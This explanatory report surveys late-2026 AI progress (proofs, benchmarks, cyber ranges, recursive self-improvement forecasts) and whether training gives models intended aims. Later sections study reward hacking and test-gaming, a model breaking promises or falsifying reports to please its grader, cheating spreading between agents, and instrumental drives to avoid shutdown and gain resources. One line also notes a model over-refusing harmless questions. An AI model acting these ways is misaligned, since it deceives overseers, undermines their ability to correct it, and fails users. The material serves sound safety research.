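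Later that month, OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about how sharply waves can focus. The result also settles several other problems, including the Kakeya conjecture, which concerns how little room is needed to turn a needle. It settles that conjecture in every dimension, whereas human mathematicians had settled the three-dimensional case only in 2025. OpenAI published the proof in *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* (2026), along with a version in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. In November, AI helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis, then perhaps the most famous open problem in mathematics. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) cites a Lean version of a more general form of the hypothesis.

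These results are superhuman in the sense that the best specialists in the world had tried and failed to get them. But they don't show how often the models succeed. Companies announce the problems their models solve, and a full comparison would also need to count the similar problems the models failed to solve.

Computer security has seen a similar jump. In December the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, reported that GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra had both taken over its hardest simulated company network without human help in every run they completed (*GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range to date*, 2026). The institute had hardened the network and planted no way in, and the models did original security research to succeed. An earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had never taken over the network.

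The test was easier than a real attack in some ways. The institute had turned off the models' safeguards, nobody was defending the network, and a setup error gave the models extra access at the start. The result also doesn't show that the models are better than the best human attackers, though they are certainly cheaper. GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost was $168, which might pay for about an hour of a professional's time.

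### Three benchmarks

Benchmarks are standard sets of tasks that allow testers to compare models. Scores on three difficult ones have risen very quickly:

| Benchmark | Early best score | Recent score | Conditions of recent score |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-3 | Under 1% (March 2026) | 79% (November 2026) | Claude Fable 5.2, standard setup |
| ARC-AGI-3 | Under 1% (March 2026) | 100% (November 2026) | GPT-6.2 Astra, setup adapted for OpenAI's models |
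| Humanity's Last Exam | 8% (January 2025) | 74.2% (November 2026) | Claude Fable 5.2, with tools |
| FrontierMath | Under 2% (November 2024) | 94% (September 2026) | Best model |

Chollet objects that deep-learning models struggle to adapt to unfamiliar situations, and he designed the ARC tests to measure that ability. ARC-AGI-3 puts the player into small video games without instructions. At launch, people could solve all of the games. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that GPT-6 Astra wrote out each game's rules in its own shorthand and needed fewer actions than the median human on 96% of levels.

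The setup makes a large difference to scores. GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on the standard setup, in which a model keeps only the notes it chooses to carry forward, and 99.9% on the adapted one, which preserves its hidden reasoning between requests. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026), quotes a similar gap for GPT-6.2 Astra, which scored 70.3% on the standard setup. The 79% for Claude comes from his *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (2026). The adapted setup is arguably the fairer comparison with people, who can remember what they were thinking a minute ago. On either setup, Chollet's objection is much weaker than it was in March.

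*Humanity's Last Exam* (2025) is a set of expert-level questions from many disciplines. The early models were tested without tools, but Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports the newer score with tools, so some of the rise comes from the tools. In July 2025 the research organisation FutureHouse estimated that about 30% of the exam's own answers in chemistry and biology were probably wrong. The exam's makers have since released a refined set of 1,000 questions, on which Claude Opus 5.5 scored 68%, according to Artificial Analysis's *Announcing Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index v5* (2026). Probably no individual could match these scores across so many subjects, but a specialist might do better on the questions in her own field.

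The FrontierMath benchmark contains unpublished mathematics problems with answers that a program can check. *FrontierMath* (Glazer and colleagues, 2024) gives an early score, and *AI wasn't overhyped* (Benjamin Todd, 2026) gives a recent one. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports 98% on the hardest tier. At that level the benchmark no longer distinguishes between the best models, and only unsolved problems can show how much further they have to go.

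### Work that experts have to judge

Models' results are less impressive on tasks whose answers can't be checked automatically. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) describes the test in which Epoch AI graded six models' work by hand against its standard for employees. No model reached the standard on any task. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, though the two roughly tie on Epoch AI's index of benchmark scores.

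On research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and struggled to pick out the key findings. They also preferred their own output to better human work, so asking a model to review its own report may not help much. But they were judged against a demanding standard, from a single organisation whose staff know the work well, and two Claude models reached the level of a contractor at analysing a data centre.

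Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that when METR asked models to design new tests of AI, its staff considered none of the designs useful, and that models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. But METR rated newer models such as Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at designing tests, up from "clearly below the bar" for the models of a year earlier.

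METR's time horizons come mostly from tasks with clear instructions and automatic scoring, which suit AI. The people it times are also new to each task, so a two-hour task is one that a new employee could finish in two hours. Someone who knew the project might need much less time. OpenAI has reported that its models do worse on tasks set by its own employees than on METR's original ones.

Naam (2026) argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that AI systems' time horizons are far shorter on real work than on benchmarks. He compares OpenAI's and Google's data on their internal work with the horizons that METR's trend implies for the same models. At an 80% success rate, the implied horizons are 33 times as long as the real ones at OpenAI and 41 times as long at Google. These ratios are uncertain because Naam inferred the METR horizons from a general index of capability. A less sceptical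 reading is that real work lags by only about 18 months, since a 33-fold gap is about five doublings at METR's current rate. But Naam finds that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly than the trend between June and October 2026. If that continues, performance on real work will fall further behind performance on benchmarks.

### Failures on easy questions

Kelly and colleagues at Google looked for questions that people find easy and models get wrong. One shows some coffee mugs and asks how many of those at the front have no steam rising. Another asks for the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign. They kept a question only if at least one of several models had failed it and at least three out of four people had solved it using no more than pen and paper. Each question has three close variants, making 544 questions in 136 families of four.

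They gave every question to 18 models six times. They then worked out how often a model would be right on a single try, and how often it would answer all four questions in a family correctly four times each, which takes sixteen correct answers in a row:

| Model | Single try | Sixteen out of sixteen |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 92.4% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 96.8% | 85.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 73.7% |
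| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 63.0% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68.7% | 18.6% |

Opus 5.5 would have scored 4.4 points more in the last column if it had not refused to answer some harmless questions.

Kelly and colleagues show that models are unreliable on easy questions, but not that people are more reliable. On the original questions in the final set, a single person was right 90.8% of the time, which is below the best models' single-try score. Nobody asked people to answer the same question repeatedly, but a person with that accuracy who made mistakes at random would get sixteen in a row right only about a fifth of the time. The selection of questions also distorts the comparison in both directions, because it removed those that many people failed and those that every model passed.

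Averaged across the models, about half of the shortfall in the last column comes from questions that a model always gets wrong, and half from questions that it gets wrong only sometimes. Most of GPT-6.2 Astra's failures are of the first kind. A user could in principle learn to avoid such questions, but they are hard to predict. When one of the better models fails in a family, it usually fails only one of the four questions and answers the other three, which are very similar, correctly every time.

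### Why ability is so uneven

A model that can do things people find hard may still fail at things people find easy. Kelly and colleagues found that human and model accuracy were negatively correlated across 19 types of question (−0.64, where −1 would mean exactly opposite rankings). People did worst on logical deduction, which models almost always got right. Counting objects and reading text in pictures were easy for people but among the models' weakest areas. People evolved excellent eyesight but no great gift for formal logic, whereas language models were trained mainly on text and then further trained on mathematics and code.

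Extra reasoning doesn't remove the weakness in visual perception, because a model that has misread a picture will mostly reason from the wrong facts. Errors of visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers. When Kelly and colleagues reduced the reasoning effort of one model, Gemini 4 Carbon, its consistency fell by 42.4 points on mathematical and rule-following questions but by only 3.1 points on visual ones.

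A model can also make mistakes by answering a familiar version of a question instead of the one asked. This happened in 8% of wrong answers, for example when the model gave the textbook solution to a riddle after someone had changed a crucial detail.

The way people use the results widens the contrast, because a success rate far too low for accounting can be enough to prove an important new theorem. Suppose a model has a 1% chance of proving such a theorem on each independent attempt, and a proof checker can recognise a correct proof. In 500 attempts, the model has a 99% chance of succeeding at least once, and the failures cost only money. A model that processes invoices with 98% accuracy has no such checker, and it has only a 72% chance of getting sixteen in a row right.

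### How much of the gap remains

No present system meets the definition of superhuman general-purpose AI. The best ones exceed all human experts on some problems in mathematics and theoretical computer science, and perform at a very high level in computer security. They still don't match competent employees at choosing what to investigate or judging which results matter, both of which are part of most professional jobs. Even within technical work, different systems lead in different subjects. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 170 on Epoch AI's index for mathematics but 164 for software engineering, where Claude Fable 5.1 scored 167.

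The gap between AI systems and people is closing fast wherever testers can measure it well, including on easy questions. Claude Fable 5.1 got sixteen out of sixteen in 49.7% of Kelly and colleagues' families, and its successor, Fable 5.2, did so in 73.7%. For work that needs expert judgement, the evidence is a few small studies and company reports, which differ on the pace. METR's ratings show clear progress within a year, while Naam's figures suggest that progress inside OpenAI is much slower than the benchmarks imply. Matt Putz of METR expects trends on such work to remain hard to establish, so people may not find out promptly when AI systems catch up.

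## Whether AI that does AI research would speed up progress

AI research is intellectual work, so AI systems that get better at it may speed up their own development. In recursive self-improvement, AI systems do the research that produces more capable AI systems, which then do more of that research. This is the modern version of Good's intelligence explosion, and the forecasts that predict superhuman AI soonest now depend on it.

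### How the loop works

To find a cheaper way to train its next model, a developer needs someone to think of a change to the training method, write the code, train a few small models with and without the change, and judge from the results whether it would still help at full size. If it would, the developer uses it in the next big training run. AI systems already write code and run experiments for their developers, and they are starting to propose ideas and choose between them. They also help train their successors directly, for example by writing practice problems.

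AI research becomes a feedback loop when a model helps develop a new model, which then takes over its work. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, mention an early case in which AlphaEvolve, an agent built by Google DeepMind, found improvements that cut the training time of language models by 1%.

That is a small gain, but a developer can copy an AI researcher, unlike a human one. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), a report by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, estimates that the chips needed to train a leading model could afterwards run hundreds of thousands of copies of it. If each copy could do a researcher's job, the research workforce would grow enormously in a very short time. The pace of progress after that would depend on whether the workforce grew faster than the remaining problems got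 harder.

### A simple growth model

Let A be the quality of AI software, measured by how much research a fixed set of chips can do. Its growth rate is:

A′/A = c L<sup>p</sup> A<sup>−q</sup>

L is research effort and c is a constant. The exponent p measures how much extra effort helps. If p were 1, doubling the effort would double the growth rate, but p is usually lower because researchers duplicate each other's work. The exponent q measures how quickly ideas get harder to find as the software improves.

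With a fixed number of human researchers, L stays the same while A rises, so growth slows. If AI does the research, better software lets the same chips do more of it, and L rises in proportion to A. The growth rate is then proportional to A<sup>p−q</sup>. Progress speeds up if p is larger than q and slows down if p is smaller. Each doubling of A takes 2<sup>q−p</sup> times as long as the one before.

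Forethought illustrates this with imaginary AI researchers who each write one paper a month, so that p is 1. The first doubling of efficiency takes two papers, after which the same chips can run two researchers, then four, then eight. In the slowing case each doubling needs three times as many papers as the last (q = 1.58), and in the accelerating case it needs only one and a half times as many (q = 0.58):

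| Doubling | AI researchers | Slowing: papers | Slowing: months | Accelerating: papers | Accelerating: months |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Second | 2 | 6 | 3 | 3 | 1.5 |
| Third | 4 | 18 | 4.5 | 4.5 | 1.1 |
| Fourth | 8 | 54 | 6.8 | 6.8 | 0.8 |

If the accelerating pattern never changed, the software would become infinitely good after eight months. That can't happen, so q must eventually rise as the software nears physical limits, but nobody knows how far away those limits are.

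Progress that is slowing down can still be very fast. In another of Forethought's examples, new ideas get harder to find, so each doubling takes 35% longer than the last. If the first doubling takes a month, the software still becomes about 30 times better within a year.

### Estimates of the returns

Economists combine the two exponents into one number, r = p/q, which is the number of times software quality doubles when total research effort doubles. Progress accelerates if r is above 1. Historical data on human research can give an estimate of r. If software has improved at a steady rate while the workforce grew, the extra effort must have just offset the growing difficulty, so r is the growth rate of software quality divided by the growth rate of effort.

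Forethought collected estimates that Epoch AI had made in this way. The central figures were 1.4 for image recognition, 0.8 for computer chess, 1.1 for linear programming and 3.5 for programs that solve logic puzzles. Even the image recognition estimate, which Forethought considered the most relevant, ranged from 0.8 to 2.4. That estimate also measured the efficiency of training models, while the growth model depends on the efficiency of running them.

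Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, adjusted such figures for limited compute and for AI researchers becoming more capable as well as more numerous. Their median r was 1.2, with a range of 0.4 to 3.6. They then simulated what would happen after AI could replace every researcher at a company, with the number of chips fixed. They gave a 60% chance that software improvements alone would produce more than three years' worth of AI progress, at the recent pace, in one year, and a 20% chance of more than ten years' worth. Much of this speed-up comes from the initial jump in the workforce, which they guess would make software progress about eight times faster before any further acceleration.

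AI could progress more in a year if chips improved as well as software. Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025), in *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?*, put the chance that progress accelerates at about 50% if AI improves only software, 75% if it also designs better chips, and 90% if robots also build the chip factories. The feedback loops that involve chip design or factories would take longer to start.

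A newer model, from Tadepalli's *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), separates two kinds of improvement that r combines. Capability is the share of research tasks that AI can do at all, and efficiency is the amount of research each chip does on those tasks. Improving efficiency alone leaves progress limited by the tasks that still need people, while improving capability alone spreads the same chips over more and more tasks. Acceleration therefore requires both returns to be above 1. Tadepalli estimates 3.45 for capability, based on METR's time horizons, and 1.07 for efficiency. Progress accelerates in 49% of his simulations, but the share is 0% in the fifth with the slowest efficiency gains and 85% in the fifth with the fastest. Published estimates of those gains differ by a factor of ten or more, so the 49% mostly reflects uncertainty about how fast efficiency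 improves.

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, asked whether the loop is already strong enough to sustain itself. They assumed that algorithmic efficiency and research effort both triple every year, which makes r equal to 1. They calculated that each extra point on Epoch AI's capability index would then have to make research about 15% more productive for the loop to sustain itself. Anthropic's models gained 16 points between February 2025 and mid-2026, and its engineers reported becoming four times as productive, or about 9% more productive per point. Cunningham and colleagues concluded that the loop was not yet self-sustaining but was getting stronger.

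A different estimate of efficiency growth could reverse that conclusion. If efficiency grew tenfold a year, which is Anson Ho's best guess, and effort still tripled, the threshold would fall to about 7% and the engineers' figure would exceed it. But Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold gain is very likely an overestimate, and a twofold gain would amount to only about 4% per point.

### Experiments need chips and time

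The main objection is that researchers need chips to test their ideas. If a million AI researchers shared the chips that a thousand human researchers use, they might spend most of their time waiting for results.

Whitfill and Wu tried to measure how far extra researchers can make up for a shortage of chips. Between 2014 and 2024, compute became much cheaper relative to salaries. If compute and researchers are good substitutes, companies should have responded by buying far more compute per employee, but if each is of little use without the other, the ratio should have changed much less. Whitfill and Wu collected data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek to estimate the strength of this response, called the elasticity of substitution. An elasticity above 1 means that extra researchers can compensate for scarce chips, while one below 1 means that the supply of chips limits how much research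 can be done, however many researchers there are.

Whitfill and Wu first estimated that the elasticity of substitution between researchers and compute was 2.58, which supports predictions of an intelligence explosion. But leading models grew over the years they studied, so a realistic experiment needed more compute. When they instead counted the number of near-full-size experiments a company could run, the estimate fell to −0.10, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If the true value is zero, adding researchers without adding experiments would not speed up progress.

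Both answers come from the same 27 observations, each covering one company in one year. The staff numbers include people who do no research, and Whitfill and Wu had to assume that every company always used a third as much compute for research as for training. Epoch AI has since estimated that OpenAI used about nine times as much compute for experiments as for final training runs in 2024. An incorrect ratio wouldn't matter if the true ratio stayed constant, but nobody outside the companies knows whether it did. The second version is probably closer to how laboratories work, since a method that helps a small model can fail in a large one. But AI systems could loosen the limit if they were better than people at predicting large-scale results from small experiments.

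*The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (Ho and Whitfill, 2025) considers an intermediate case, in which compute accounts for about two-thirds of research effort. Doubling the number of researchers without adding chips then raises effort by only 26%. This cuts r to about a third of its previous value, which puts it below 1. Davidson and Houlden's figure of 1.2 already includes an allowance for scarce compute, so the disagreement is over how large that allowance should be. Experiments could help settle this, as the paper's title suggests. A laboratory could give extra compute to randomly chosen teams and compare their progress with that of other teams.

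Training time is a further limit, because training a large model takes months and adding researchers doesn't by itself shorten the run. Forethought answers that better methods also shorten runs, because a method that needs half the compute lets the same chips finish in half the time. Developers have usually used such savings to make models better, but they could choose shorter runs instead. When Davidson and Houlden changed their model so that some of the progress goes into faster training, their broad conclusion held.

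If gains in efficiency depend on ever larger models, as the results of Gundlach and colleagues suggest, a developer could also run out of improvements that work at its current scale. But Cunningham and colleagues point out that researchers may have found methods suited to larger models only because they were building larger models.

Progress might also speed up only in some areas. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help most where a program can check the result, as when it makes code run faster. But code that already uses half of a chip's capacity can be made at most twice as fast. They think progress is more likely to accelerate in the near term in tasks like coding and mathematics than across all economically useful work. Even a self-sustaining loop might therefore not quickly produce a system that beats experts at nearly everything.

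### How much AI already speeds up the laboratories

Most of the published figures come from the companies. Cunningham and colleagues collected several:

- Anthropic reported that the amount of code each engineer added per day rose about eightfold between 2024 and the second quarter of 2026.
- Anthropic compared its models with human researchers at choosing what to do next in a research project. Claude Mythos Preview made the better choice 64% of the time in April 2026, up from 50% for models released in 2025.
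- OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute spent on running AI coding tools had grown 100-fold in six months.

None of these figures measures progress directly. Engineers can add more code without learning anything new, and OpenAI's figure shows how much its staff use AI, not how much they gain from it. People are also poor judges of their own productivity. In a 2025 study, Becker and colleagues found that AI made experienced programmers slower, even though the programmers believed it had made them faster.

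In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, made a stronger claim in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). He wrote that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since roughly that summer, mainly because AI was helping to build the next generation of AI. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, he has since proposed legal speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement. A company that sells AI has an interest in appearing to be ahead, but less interest in inviting regulation.

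The best independent evidence is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR staff spent eleven weeks at the company, interviewed about 15 employees and studied internal data on benchmarks, compute, staffing and AI use. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

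Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports METR's estimate that scores on Anthropic's version of Epoch AI's index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other analyses of the benchmarks gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the figure was 1.4. Anthropic may have understated its earlier scores, which would exaggerate the recent rise, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' are.

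*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the speed-up. METR tentatively guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration, and it found no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year. METR took no payment from Anthropic, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR considered most informative, so outsiders can't check how well that evidence supports these conclusions.

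The report is good evidence that AI is speeding up research at Anthropic, but not that the pace will keep rising by itself. In the growth model, adding AI to the workforce raises L, which speeds up progress whatever r is. Only the later doublings show whether r is above 1, and one year of faster progress is too short to tell.

Anthropic defines "dramatically accelerated progress" as progress twice as fast as its fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to research, with AI as a plausible cause. In a filing for its planned share sale, the company wrote that it "may imminently meet" this threshold. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, thinks METR's findings show that Anthropic has already crossed it. She works at METR but had no part in the assessment. Her reading is reasonable if the correct figure is 1.9, but not if it is 1.4.

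### Forecasts of superhuman AI

The AI Futures Project is a forecasting group best known for *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario in which AI research becomes automated and leads to superintelligence within a year. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), published five days after METR's report, gives the group's latest forecasts. The forecasters now all think a "Superhuman AI Researcher" will probably arrive in 2027 unless there is a substantial deliberate slowdown. The term means AI good enough that a company would rather rely on it alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. Daniel Kokotajlo, who had expected it soonest, previously gave it only a 50% chance of arriving before 2029.

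They also give a 35% to 65% chance that AI will outperform top human experts at virtually all tasks before 2028, which would be very close to superhuman general-purpose AI.

The group used several methods to date the Superhuman AI Researcher:

| Method | Result |
|---|---|
| Run the group's full model and keep only the runs that match METR's findings | February 2027 |
| Extend recent growth in "research taste", the ability to choose good experiments | July or September 2027 |
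| Extend the rise in research speed-up per point of capability | July or December 2027 |
| Extend Anthropic's data on how many research tasks AI can do | Late 2027 |
| Extend the speed-up that employees report | Mid-2028 |

The results mostly don't confirm one another independently. The second method assumes that the recent fast pace continues, and several of the others depend on what Anthropic or its staff have reported. The earliest date relies on an AI-driven speed-up of 1.7, which Lifland and colleagues calculated from METR's figures. If METR's estimate for all developers is the better one, the speed-up is only about 1.3.

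A further problem with the full model is that, less than three months earlier, even Kokotajlo's version had given less than a 4% chance of a 1.7-fold speed-up by November 2026. Keeping the few runs that matched means relying on a model that has just forecast badly. Lifland and colleagues looked for the reason but reached no strong conclusion.

Other forecasters reacted to METR's report too. *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that the alignment researcher Paul Christiano thinks AI systems could take over within 6 to 12 months, and that the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel now expects superintelligence by 2030. It also notes that many people are sceptical.

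### How good the forecasters have been

The AI Futures Project has erred in both directions. In February, *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) found that measurable progress had reached only about 65% of the pace in the group's *AI 2027* scenario, a figure that later data raised to about 75%. In April, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) moved Kokotajlo's median date for fully automated coding from late 2029 to mid-2028, partly because METR's time horizons were growing faster than expected. The group's forecasts shortened only slightly in August, then changed a lot in November. By its calculation, AI is now speeding up research five months earlier than in *AI 2027*. The group deserves credit for publishing its mistakes, but its forecasts have moved so much in a year that they could easily move again.

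Forecasters outside the group had given a large speed-up low odds. In August 2025 METR published a pilot study that surveyed experts and superforecasters, people with excellent records of forecasting world events. It asked how likely it was that effective compute would start growing three times as fast by 2029. Effective compute combines chips and algorithms. Cunningham and colleagues report a median answer of 20% from the experts and 8% from the superforecasters. In May 2026 Jack Clark of Anthropic gave a 60% chance that an AI system able to build its own successor would exist by the end of 2028.

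None of these forecasts has reached its target date. METR's findings at Anthropic make the superforecasters' 8% look too low, but they concern only one company, and a doubling of its pace is well short of a tripling.

Even a good record on near-term questions would be only weak evidence that a forecaster can predict when superhuman AI will arrive. She could do well just by extending current trends, whereas superhuman AI in 2027 probably requires progress to accelerate further and to spread to work that needs expert judgement. The outcomes of near-term questions are also usually related. If models improve faster than expected, benchmark scores and revenue tend to rise together, so a forecaster who is right about one thing will often be right about many.

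## Whether training gives AI systems the aims people intend

Superhuman AI would be much less worrying if developers could be confident that it would do what they intended. Training alone doesn't give them that confidence, because it adjusts a model's weights according to how well the model's behaviour scores, and several different aims can lead to the same high-scoring behaviour. An "aim" here means a result that a system's behaviour tends to bring about, whether or not the system has anything like desires.

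### One score, several possible aims

Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, describe a well-known video game example. Researchers rewarded an agent for collecting a coin that always lay at the right-hand end of the level. When they moved the coin, the agent often ran past it to the right-hand end. Getting the coin and running right had earned the same reward during training, so the researchers could not tell from the training scores which of the two the agent had learned.

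A system can also learn to please its grader. Suppose a company trains a coding agent on 1,000 programming tasks and grades its work with automatic tests. In 980 tasks the tests are right, but in the other 20 a test contains a mistake, so correct code fails. The agent might learn to give users working code or to satisfy the tests:

| | Aims to help the user | Aims to please the grader |
|---|---|---|
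| 980 tasks with correct tests | Writes correct code and passes | Writes correct code and passes |
| 20 tasks with a faulty test | Writes correct code and fails | Games the test and passes |
| Training score | 98% | 100% |
| Real work that nobody tests | Writes correct code | Hard to predict |

Suppose the agent starts out trying to please the grader only 1% of the time, and each round of training changes the odds between the two tendencies in proportion to their scores. The odds that it tries to please the grader then rise by about 2% a round, and after about 455 rounds it does so 99% of the time. Real training adjusts billions of weights rather than choosing between two ready-made tendencies, but the effect of a small flaw in the grading can build up over a long run in much the same way.

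If the company then repairs the 20 faulty tests, both tendencies score 100%. Training no longer favours either, so the agent stays as it is. If the company punishes the cheating it catches, the agent might learn to stop cheating, or to cheat only where nobody looks. Judged by its scores, the agent would look nearly perfect in both cases.

The example shows that developers can't tell from a high score alone whether a system has the aims they intended. None of this shows that trained systems usually have the wrong aims. Developers also train models on examples of honest and helpful behaviour, and helping the user may often be the easier pattern to learn.

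### Resources and shutdown

Bostrom and others have argued that even a trivial wrong aim may be harmful, because almost any long-term goal gives a capable system a reason to gain resources and avoid shutdown. The computer scientist Stuart Russell gives the example of a robot told to fetch coffee, which it can't do if someone switches it off. Money, computing power and access to other machines would also help with nearly any large project. A system might pursue these things, and try to stay switched on, as means to its goal, even if nobody had designed it to seek power or survival. Philosophers call such aims instrumental goals.

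A simple count shows why the argument applies to so many goals. Suppose switching a system off leads to one outcome, while leaving it on lets it bring about any of four others. If each of the five is equally likely to be the best outcome for the system's goal, staying on is better for 80% of possible goals. If a more capable system could reach 99 outcomes by staying on, the share would be 99%. In 2021 Alexander Turner and colleagues proved similar but more general theorems.

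The count assumes that every goal is equally likely, but training makes some goals more likely than others. The count also assumes that the system plans far enough ahead for shutdown to matter. A model that aims only to finish its current task has little reason to gather resources for next year.

Yann LeCun has a more basic objection, that such drives are not inherent in intelligence. He argues that people want status and survival because evolution gave those wants to a social species, and that machines will have only the drives engineers give them. He is right that skill at solving problems doesn't create a wish for power. A chess program defends its king but does nothing to stop a user from closing the program. But Bostrom's argument is that power is useful as a means to other goals, so it doesn't require the machine to want power for its own sake. LeCun's reply also assumes that engineers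 can choose a system's drives, when with present methods they can only choose the training and observe the result.

### Measuring reward-seeking

Højmark and colleagues, who work at OpenAI and the safety research organisation Apollo Research, found a way to test whether a model is trying to please its grader. They define reward-seeking as the degree to which a model's behaviour depends on its beliefs about what the grader rewards. They measure it by changing those beliefs and observing how much the model's behaviour changes.

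To test whether a model favours its grader over its users, researchers take two copies of the model and train each on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and company memos. One copy learns that the grader prefers one style of code and that users prefer another, while the other copy learns the reverse. Both then do the same programming tasks. If each copy writes in the style it was taught the grader prefers, the model favours the grader. Stating the preferences in the prompt would be less reliable, because a capable model may recognise the test. One model that did so chose the users' style because it reasoned that graders would reward that choice.

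The team checked the method on three models it had deliberately trained to please the grader, users and OpenAI's leadership, respectively. On short programming tasks, the method identified the right party each time. On three harder sets of tasks, it failed to show the user-pleasing model putting users ahead of the grader. Højmark and colleagues attribute this to the weak training of that model, which is plausible, but the method still had an imperfect record before they applied it to anything else.

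They then tested four snapshots of OpenAI's o3 model, taken at different points in a reinforcement learning run without safety training. They trained 36 versions of each snapshot, one for every combination of three choices of coding style, six pairs of parties and both directions of disagreement. The tendency to side with the grader rose during the run, while the balance between the other parties changed comparatively little. The rise was clear on two of the four main sets of tasks, and results were mixed on the other two.

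A further experiment concerned honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, and could finish its task only by breaking the promise. In one condition, the documents described a grader that rewarded finishing the task and leaders who wanted honesty. In the other, the grader rewarded honesty and the leaders wanted the task finished. The table gives the share of runs in which the model broke its promise:

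| Snapshot | Grader rewards finishing | Grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The belief that the grader rewarded finishing the task roughly doubled the odds that the early snapshot would break its promise, and multiplied them by about 68 for the late snapshot. In one run, the late snapshot's reasoning included both that the leadership treated any deception as a failure and that the grader would check only the tests, and it then broke its promise. The pattern held in a second experiment, in which the model could falsify a report to regulators.

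These snapshots had not been through the safety training that OpenAI gives its public models, so the figures don't show how often o3 deceives its users. The team concluded that the change could not be adequately explained by the late snapshot having absorbed the documents better. The effect also varies between models. Training that encouraged cheating on tests raised the average shift towards the grader's preferred style from 33 to 86 percentage points in one open model, but only from 2 to 15 points in another.

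If reward-seeking is common, it weakens the usual evidence that a model is safe. A reward-seeking model that expects to be tested for honesty will behave honestly during the test. More training against bad behaviour may teach it more about what graders check without changing its aims.

### How cheating spreads between agents

A model can behave very differently around other agents even if its weights never change. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) studied agents that cheat by exploiting flaws in how their work is graded. Vaid ran 17 experiments on 20,111 agents, using six frontier models, and registered the plans in advance, which makes it harder to select flattering results afterwards.

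Each agent received a programming problem with one faulty test and instructions not to game the test. An agent that behaved honestly could either report the fault or hand in correct code and fail that test. When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. In teams, agents could read a shared record of their teammates' code, labelled "accepted" or "rejected". Of the agents that saw an accepted cheat, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

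A single accepted cheat was often enough, though models differed:

| Model | No accepted cheats | One | Three |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 44% | 96% | 100% |
| GPT-4.1 | 9% | 86% | 94% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 17% | 58% | 68% |

Vaid suggests that the "accepted" label may act as permission, or that the record may show agents a method that works. Both probably matter. Telling lone agents that code passing the visible tests would be accepted led 30 of 68 to cheat, although it showed them no method. Agents also copied cheats that had not been approved. In one experiment, an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, and 34% of the agents that saw them cheated anyway.

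Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents, each of which could see the work of six neighbours. One planted agent cheated in every round. Of the agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. Warnings from honest agents held the overall rate of cheating to 12% after three rounds, compared with 30% without them.

The habit did not always last. When the networks moved on to a second problem, all 3,055 agents followed the rule. But within a single conversation, 70% of agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated again on a new problem, compared with 32% of agents that started with an empty record.

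One model, Claude Opus 5.5, never copied a cheat. It saw an accepted cheat in 84 cases and reported the faulty test every time. Differences in alignment training may explain this, but Vaid notes that another team found an older Claude model copying cheats far more often than GPT-5.5 did. Every task was a programming problem with a faulty test. Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, so they provide little evidence of how often models would start cheating on their own.

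### The Hugging Face incident

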